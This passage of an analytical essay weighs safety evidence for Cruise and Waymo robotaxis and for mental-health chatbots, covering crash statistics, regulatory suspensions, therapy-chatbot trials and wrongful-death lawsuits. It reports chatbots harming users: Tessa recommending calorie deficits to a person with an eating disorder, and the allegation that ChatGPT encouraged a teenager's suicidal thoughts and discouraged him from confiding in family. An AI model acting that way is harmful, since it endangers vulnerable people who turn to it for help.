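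The finding about intent looked weaker after Cruise admitted in November 2024 to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. NHTSA had separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to report its mileage. Cruise also paid the utilities commission $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

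These penalties came to about $2.1 million, little compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. The lost time hurt the business far more. With driverless service still not running after the DMV's suspension, GM decided in December 2024 to stop funding robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and moved the remaining work to driver-assistance systems for private cars.

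### Cruise's safety statistics

Cruise published two comparisons with human drivers in 2023, both covering its first million driverless miles.

| Type of collision | Cruise's first estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 54% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Robotaxi was the primary contributor | 92% fewer | 94% fewer |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 73% fewer | 74% fewer |

For the revised estimate, researchers at the University of Michigan, working with GM and Virginia Tech, studied 5.6 million miles of driving by human ridehail drivers. They left out some roads with speed limits above 35 mph, according to Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. These drivers were a much fairer baseline than the national average. Cruise was refining its estimate for the same million miles, so the improvement from 54 to 65 percent came from the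 new baseline and not from the cars. The researchers' estimate of the human crash rate was about 30 percent higher than the one Cruise had first used.

Outsiders had trouble checking the results. Templeton notes in *Waymo And Cruise have Both Hit 1M Miles With No Driver* that Waymo described every incident involving contact in its first million miles, while Cruise declined to provide similar information. California did require crash reports, and a journalist whose article was republished by Newsio (2023) read both companies' filings, which described 102 crashes in roughly six million driverless miles, overwhelmingly at low speed. These combined figures support the view that robotaxis rarely had serious crashes, but they do not show how Cruise's record compared with Waymo's.

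There was much less evidence on severe harm. Cruise's cars had covered up to five million driverless miles by late October, according to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024). At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths over that distance. Even zero deaths in five million miles would be statistically compatible with a death rate some 50 times the human average.

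Counting collisions also misses the worst part of the October 2 crash, when the car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The crash adds one collision to the total with or without the dragging. Cruise would probably have left it out of the "primary contributor" count, because the Nissan's driver started it. In its recall filing, the company estimated that without the software update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. A flaw that rare could easily have gone unnoticed in the million miles behind Cruise's safety claims.

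### A weak claim from an untrustworthy company

Cruise's leaders relied on the net-safety argument within a day of the crash. Engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them. But that record could at best show that the cars were safer than human drivers. The engineers were asking whether to keep using cars with a known flaw while they prepared a safer version, the same choice that Guidant faced with its unsold defibrillators.

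Waiting would have reduced safety very little. Cruise drove about two million driverless miles in California in 2023. It claimed that its cars had 74 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. If they reduced deaths by the same proportion, a year without them would mean about 0.02 additional deaths. The DMV also left Waymo's permits in place, so San Francisco kept a robotaxi service whose later record gives much stronger evidence of safety.

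Vogt asked the DMV's director whether it made sense to suspend a permit over an accident that a human had caused. That was a reasonable objection to blaming Cruise for the first impact, but it did not apply to the dragging or to the company's silence. The DMV suspended the permit mainly because it could not trust Cruise, and its order did not discuss the safety statistics. Cruise's net-safety claim was too weak on serious injuries to make up for that distrust.

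Cruise might have been suspended even if it had disclosed everything, as an earlier death in Arizona suggests. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and discarded her previous positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Eight days later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing because of the crash, without any accusation of a cover-up. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving division in 2020. If Cruise had been candid, it might have faced a similar but shorter suspension, since it had developed a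 software fix by early November 2023.

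## Waymo's safety record and its removal from freeways in 2026

When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, it let Waymo keep driving. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" there. By then Waymo had reported 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The ban is compatible with that record because the record covers city streets but not freeways.

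### The record and the human benchmark

Waymo regularly updates its comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
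| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the robotaxi.

The expected number comes from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeway driving. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which gives a rate that can be fairly compared with a single robotaxi's. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

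The researchers then give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense districts. For the any-injury comparison, they also raise the human rate by about 47 percent, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. They do not correct the rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavorable to Waymo. They cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

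The benchmark still includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addresses the problem of old cars. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

### Three serious crashes

If 55 fewer crashes is a 95 percent reduction, that implies human drivers would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo had three. The city figures imply that two of Waymo's three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

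Three serious crashes is a small count, so luck could have affected it. If serious crashes happen independently at a steady rate, a count of three is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. That is 1 to 15 percent of the human benchmark of 58, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent, provided that the benchmark is right and Waymo has counted every serious crash.

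Waymo's count may have missed a serious crash. The company adds a crash to this category only once it has a police report that classes the injury as serious or fatal. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix. In June 2026 an SUV driver ran into a stopped Waymo in nearby Scottsdale and went to the hospital with serious injuries, according to the company's federal report, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Phoenix figures include at most one of these crashes. Waymo may not have received a police report for the other, or the police may have judged the SUV driver's injuries less severe. Even if Waymo had missed three serious crashes, doubling the total, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

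Another objection is that the record combines many versions of the software. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who cautions that the technology may have changed since Waymo recorded many of those miles. That is a fair caution about any average, but Waymo's successive updates to its figures suggest that its cars have not become more dangerous. Waymo reported a 92 percent reduction and 35 fewer serious crashes through December 2025, figures that also imply three such crashes against 38 expected. Over the next six months, Waymo added about 100 million miles without adding a serious crash, when human drivers would have had about 20, though late police reports could change that.

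### Why the insurance institute found 68 percent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property, crashes with a human driving, and incidents that weren't really crashes. After reading the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of them to the police.

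Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent).

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
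| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Human comparison | Weighted toward areas where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas |
| Unreported human crashes | Added for any-injury crashes | Not added |
| All crashes worth reporting | No headline figure | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No separate figure |

The 68 and 95 percent figures differ mainly because they cover different crashes. The IIHS total includes crashes that only dent doors or bumpers, and a robotaxi can do little to prevent another driver from running into it at a red light. IIHS found that Waymos hit the car in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other cars hit Waymos from behind only 40 percent less often, a difference that could be due to chance. A 2024 comparison over 7.1 million miles, summarized in *Where ADS Crashes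 Differ* (2026), showed the same pattern, with 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes.

The two headline figures for injury crashes almost match, but the figures for San Francisco differ widely. After the 47 percent increase for unreported crashes, IIHS's injury rate for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.96 per million miles, and Waymo's benchmark is 1.95. The two are also close in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 and the IIHS rate would be 1.87. Geography probably explains most of this gap, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its figure toward the crowded districts it serves.

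San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. If the city's serious-injury benchmark were too high by the same factor, the expected total would fall to about 34. Waymo's three serious crashes would still be a 91 percent reduction, and the low end of the confidence range would be about 75 percent.

IIHS used its own methods and judgment in the study, but it had to rely on Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions. It also found that 31 of the 64 crashed robotaxis were empty. This helps explain the low injury rate, since an empty car has nobody inside to injure. It can't fully explain the rate, because Waymo's airbags deploy with or without passengers and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent.

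### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

IIHS recorded no fatal crashes involving Waymos in those 50 million miles. By the rule of three, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate of fatal crashes is below 3/n per mile after n miles without one. This is because, at a rate of r per mile, the chance of no fatal crashes in n miles is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3.

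For 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on the rate is six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a fatal-crash rate nearly three times that of human drivers. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to support stronger claims, and how long that would take at 4 million miles a week.

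| Claim about fatal crashes | Miles with none | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below that of human drivers | 136 million | 8 months |
| At least 50% lower | 272 million | 1.3 years |
| At least 80% lower | 680 million | 3.3 years |
| At least 95% lower | 2.7 billion | 13 years |

These distances depend on the baseline. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would make the distances 60 to 100 percent longer.

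Waymo's record is no longer clean. At least three fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars, and in each one another driver or rider set off the collision:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla traveling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed a man, according to an incident tracker from Humanoid Liability.
- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. A second vehicle then ran him over and fled, Boing Boing (2025) reported.
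- In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and sent him into the opposite lane, where he hit a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

The first two fall within the 271 million miles. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, which gives an upper limit of 2.3 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. The evidence on deaths favors Waymo but is not conclusive. Waymo says that it has driven too few miles for a significant result, and it publishes no separate comparison for deaths.

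Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the low serious-injury rate, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

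### Mistakes that crash rates miss

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious or stopped in a bad place. In Scottsdale, a teenager stepped out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still would have been right in the Cruise crash, but here it prolonged the harm.

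Another case shows a gap in the statistics. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane for more than two minutes. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway, and would have excluded it on a city street too because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but if robotaxis stop in odd places more often than people do, the omission makes robotaxis look safer by comparison.

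Crash rates also omit dangerous behavior that happens to hurt nobody. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district counted at least 19 times a Waymo had passed a school bus stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the district reported more violations afterward, and the company filed a recall in December. None of these incidents injured a child, so they added nothing to the injury rate. Waymo cars have also driven onto flooded roads.

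### From the May pause to the November order

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The company stopped freeway rides in May and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct the software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The cars did not have to go to a garage and stayed off freeways until the update was ready. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides began to return in late July.

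The correction did not work well enough. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and video of the attempt spread on social media.

The DMV's order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, quotes the agency as saying that Waymo's cars had kept entering work zones "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after similar incidents on May 18. The order covers driverless rides and driverless testing on California freeways. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. A spokesperson told the Associated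 Press that the recent incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

The ban has no set end date and lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. By early December 2026, the DMV had not announced that Waymo had met this condition.

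### Overreaction or limited response

People who see the ban as an overreaction can point out that nobody was hurt. Human drivers also enter work zones, and crashes there kill hundreds of Americans a year, yet the DMV made no comparison with human drivers in its public statement. The six days between the Burlingame incident and the order also seem inconsistent with the word "imminent". Reimer thinks the public expects robotaxis to work perfectly and shouldn't.

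The safety record, however, is a weak defense on this point because Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS study both exclude freeways. None of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 mph, and nearly half happened where the limit was 25 mph or less. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so an error that would cause a minor injury on a city street could kill a road worker on a freeway.

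The lack of collisions is not very reassuring either. By the rule of three, it would take a long series of harmless incursions to show that they are safe. If 20 cars had entered work zones without hitting anyone, the chance of hitting someone on the next occasion could still be as high as about 14 percent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 15 percent, which is slightly too high for so few trials.)

The incidents also appeared to stem from a shared flaw. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, and similar mistakes had occurred months earlier in two states. Waymo's earlier remedy had failed. Road workers would bear much of the danger without having chosen to ride in a robotaxi, so Waymo's freeway driving might shift risk onto them even if it turns out to be safer overall.

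The I-280 incident also weakens the case for a narrower order. The DMV could have told Waymo to avoid scheduled closures, but that would not have covered police traffic breaks, which are unscheduled. The agency had also already tried a milder response in May. Unlike its order against Cruise, this one did not accuse the company of misleading anyone, and it let Waymo keep operating on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week there. On the facts so far, the order looks like a limited response to a repeated flaw, though the DMV could strengthen its case by publishing how often the incursions happened per freeway mile.

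### What a shutdown would cost

In June, when its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo (2026) estimated that they were avoiding about 13 injury crashes a week and one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. On those figures, closing the entire service for four weeks, rather than only its freeway operations, would lead to about 52 additional injury crashes, including three or four with serious or fatal injuries. Closing it for a year would lead to about 680, including about 45 with serious or fatal injuries.

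The IIHS rates give a lower estimate. Human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.28, so replacing Waymo's 4 million weekly miles with human driving would add about five injury crashes a week, or 250 a year. This estimate leaves out unreported human crashes, so the true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

Both estimates assume that people would drive every mile that Waymo stopped driving. Streetsblog (2026) objects that Waymo's rides have not replaced dangerous car trips. The objection is sound, because without Waymo some passengers would take a bus, walk or stay at home, and some of the miles that robotaxis drive empty would disappear. Streetsblog also notes that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. That rise is weak evidence of Waymo's effect, because Waymo drove only about 0.02 percent as many miles as human drivers in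 the areas and years that IIHS studied.

If human drivers replaced only half of Waymo's miles, a full shutdown would cause about five additional injury crashes a week instead of 13, based on Waymo's own rates. It would reduce injury crashes only if human drivers replaced less than about 18 percent of those miles. That seems unlikely for a taxi service, so a full shutdown would almost certainly injure more people than it protected, unless Waymo's cars had a newly discovered flaw serious enough to outweigh their record.

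Nobody can do the same calculation for the freeway ban. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon et al., 2025) gives human crash benchmarks for freeways in several of Waymo's cities, but Waymo has not published its own freeway crash rate, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. The ban's effect on safety also depends on how passengers travel instead. If they take a Waymo on city streets, each million diverted miles would add about 0.7 injury crashes at Waymo's current rate, minus the crashes the cars would have had on the freeway. If they switch to a human driver who uses the freeway, the ban could raise or lower their risk. The ban also slows the collection of driverless freeway data, since tests with a specialist behind the wheel do not count toward Waymo's driverless record.

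## Chatbots, eating disorders and suicide

On May 30, 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, shut down a chatbot called Tessa after it gave dieting tips to a woman with a history of eating disorders. A randomized trial had found modest benefits from a different version of Tessa, so its results don't show that NEDA gave up a useful product over one bad conversation. The evidence of benefit is weaker for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which far more people turn to in a crisis. OpenAI has published figures on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but a safety record like Waymo's would need figures on what happens to those people afterward.

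### Tessa's trial and Tessa's failure

Tessa delivered an eight-session program for women aged 18 to 30 who worried a great deal about their weight but did not have an eating disorder. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) randomly assigned 700 women to Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more among Tessa's users, and their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advises NEDA, told The Hospitalist (2022) that comparing the chatbot with a waiting list made it hard to know whether it worked better than other kinds of help.

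In the trial, Tessa could send only replies that its developers had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team prepared it by reviewing up to 52,129 user comments over six months and rewriting replies that didn't fit. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" After many corrections, the team found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines.

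In 2022 Cass, which operated Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon recommended a calorie deficit and a weekly weight-loss target. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots. NEDA said Cass had never told it about the new feature, while Cass said the contract covered the feature.

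The generative feature may not explain every bad reply. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity had complained that Tessa was urging her to eat only "healthy" snacks. Cass said this text was prewritten, and the lead researcher denied that her team had written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an algorithm classified the mood of each comment. That is correct but matters little here, because the algorithm helped choose among prewritten replies and could not have composed a diet plan.

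NEDA also planned to offer Tessa to anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder, according to The Hospitalist, whereas the developers had designed the program for women without one. Dieting advice is most dangerous for people with eating disorders, whom the research had left out. The trial therefore could not justify keeping the 2023 version, just as Waymo's record on city streets could not justify its freeway service. But the trial did give NEDA some reason to restore the prewritten version for women at risk.

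The right baseline for Tessa is also unclear. NEDA was closing a helpline that had served tens of thousands of people a year. Its chief executive had told volunteers that NEDA would "pivot" to Tessa, though she later said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions. The helpline's workers objected that a chatbot could not replace human empathy, CBS News reported. Tessa looked helpful compared with a waiting list, but nobody had compared it with the helpline.

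### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that in a test using more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

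OpenAI's post did not convert the first figure into a number of people. The figure comes to 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users that the company claimed that month. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) uses a later figure of 900 million users and gets 1.35 million.

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, and it warns that error rates such as the 9 percent figure do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying that figure by 1.2 million people therefore does not give the number of people ChatGPT harms each week. OpenAI estimated that the update had reduced bad replies in real conversations by 65 percent, but it did not publish the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

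The calculation also mixes people with conversations. Someone in crisis may talk to ChatGPT many times in a week. If each conversation independently had a 1 percent chance of producing a bad reply, a person who had 30 conversations would have a 26 percent chance of receiving at least one. So 108,000 could be too low or too high, even as a count of people who receive a bad reply.

A reply might break the guidelines without affecting the user, and one that follows them might still leave someone worse off. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

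The count of people at risk is also uncertain because such conversations are rare. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is considering suicide in a given week, and that a detector finds 90 percent of these users but wrongly flags six in 10,000 others. It would flag 0.15 percent of all users, and 40 percent of those flags would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

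Above all, neither figure shows what would have happened without ChatGPT. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died at that rate, about 1,400 would die every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arrived at a similar figure, 1,500, in a September 2025 interview and said the company probably hadn't saved those people's lives. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* likewise argues that with this many users, some deaths are to be expected.

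That argument is a good reply to anyone who treats each death as proof that a chatbot caused it, but it does not show that chatbots are harmless. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1 percent, about 700 more people would die each year, and nobody could detect that increase, or a 1 percent reduction, by looking at the total.

### What a claim of net benefit would need

Defenders of chatbots often compare them with no help at all, which is the right baseline for some people. In the United States, four in ten teenagers who have had major depression in the past year report receiving no mental-health services (AJMC, 2026). But many people who confide in chatbots do have other help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical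 care, and the most common reason respondents gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people.

The survey used volunteers from an online panel, so it cannot establish what share of all users have a therapist. It does show that a chatbot may replace a conversation with a friend or doctor. A chatbot that is better than nothing could still harm someone who would otherwise have had that conversation.

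A claim of net benefit must also rest on outcomes, such as symptoms, suicide attempts and deaths. Varadarajan and colleagues write that no clinical test of general-purpose chatbots' replies has been shown to predict outcomes for high-risk users. In their survey, the more severe people's problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to direct them to crisis services. A reply that scores well because it recommends a hotline may therefore be unwelcome to the people most at risk, though it could still help them.

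Research on 988, the American crisis line launched in 2022, shows how hard it is to turn good service into fewer deaths. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) found that states with weaker call centers answered more calls after the launch. But it detected no fall in suicide deaths and could rule out even a modest short-term reduction. Another study, described in Scientific American, found 11 percent fewer suicide deaths than expected among adolescents and young adults, a difference of more than 4,300. Deaths fell further in the states where calls had risen most, which is some evidence that the hotline was responsible.

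The two studies examined different age groups and used different comparisons, so both could be right. The same research would be much harder to do on ChatGPT, because it became available almost everywhere at once, leaving few places for comparison, and only OpenAI knows who uses it.

A trial large enough to measure deaths would also be difficult. Suppose that one in 1,000 participants would die by suicide within a year, and that a chatbot reduced this by a fifth. Researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they measured suicide attempts instead, and a chatbot reduced the share of participants who made one from 5 percent to 4 percent, they would need about 6,700 people in each group. A leading AI company could afford a trial of that size.

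Studies should report results for minors separately, because an average could hide a shift in risk from adults to children, as happened with early airbags. Teenagers may have less access to care than adults, so a good chatbot could help them more, but they may also be easier to influence. OpenAI's estimates do not distinguish minors from adults, and most of the trials enrolled adults. One of Tessa's developers is now recruiting 13- to 17-year-olds for an eating-disorder prevention trial, according to the listing on Syfrah.

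### Trials of mental-health chatbots

The best-known result in the chatbots' favor comes from Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built. They gave 106 adults access to it and put another 104 on a waiting list. All had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51 percent on average among users diagnosed with depression.

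This figure compares users with their own earlier scores, and many people with depression improve without treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that depression scores fell over eight weeks by 7.9 points among people using Therabot and by 4.2 points among those on the waiting list. About half of the improvement with Therabot would therefore probably have happened anyway, but the remaining 3.7 points are a substantial benefit.

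But staff supervised Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. At the same rates, a service with a million users would need about 140,000 safety interventions and 120,000 corrections over a similar period. Heinz said in 2025 that no generative system was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

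The results of three other trials are more mixed. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a year-long American trial of a maternal-health chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial of 21 days of conversation with an AI companion.

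| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders |
| ChatGPT | 147 adults, in three groups | No chatbot | Improvement on one of two depression scales, none shown for anxiety or well-being |
| Maternal-health chatbot | 400 pregnant people and new parents | Monthly children's books | No difference in depression or anxiety |
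| AI companion | 183 people | Word games | No overall difference in loneliness or relationships |

In these four trials, chatbots looked helpful when the comparison group received nothing, but not when it received something else to do. People who know they are receiving nothing may report less improvement, which would exaggerate a chatbot's effect. The trials also differed in many other ways, including how ill the participants were, so four are too few to show that the choice of comparison group explains the results. Still, the pattern supports Attia's objection to the Tessa trial.

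Kuta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on ChatGPT, but their study lasted only three weeks and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. It also tested models from the winter of 2024–25, which OpenAI had replaced with a newer default by the time the results appeared in April 2026.

Reviews that combine many trials find small benefits at best. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarizes an analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations, so a typical chatbot user ended up with milder symptoms than about 58 percent of the comparison group. The effect could have been zero under a stricter calculation. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. Of the 20 trials, 14 had a high risk of bias.

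*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, which combines ten trials, also found a small benefit for depression and none for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, which covers 11 trials, found a larger average effect, but the results varied so much that the next trial might find no benefit. Overall, chatbots probably relieve mild or moderate depression a little, at least for a few weeks.

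### Evidence about suicide

These results provide little evidence about people who are suicidal. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. The remaining evidence is mostly users' reports about themselves.

The strongest evidence of benefit is a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. When asked about its effects, 30 of them said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Their answers are more convincing because nobody had prompted them to mention suicide. But the survey had no comparison group, so some of these students might have recovered anyway. It also could not include anyone who had died, so it would have missed any deaths the chatbot contributed to.

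In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more harmful behavior by chatbots, and more dependence on them, than other participants did. They reported benefits at similar rates. People at higher risk may simply bring up more dangerous subjects, so this doesn't prove that chatbots made them worse. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review that covered 119 papers and listed 22 kinds of mental-health harm from chatbots. According to the review, it remains unclear how often problems such as excessive agreement with users occur and what effects they have.

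### Lawsuits over deaths

Much of the public debate is about individual deaths. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an abusive emotional relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement left open whether the app had caused any of the deaths.

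In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him dangerous information. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says he was suicidal before he used ChatGPT and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is accurate, he died despite those referrals, which is a reason not to judge a chatbot's safety by its replies alone.

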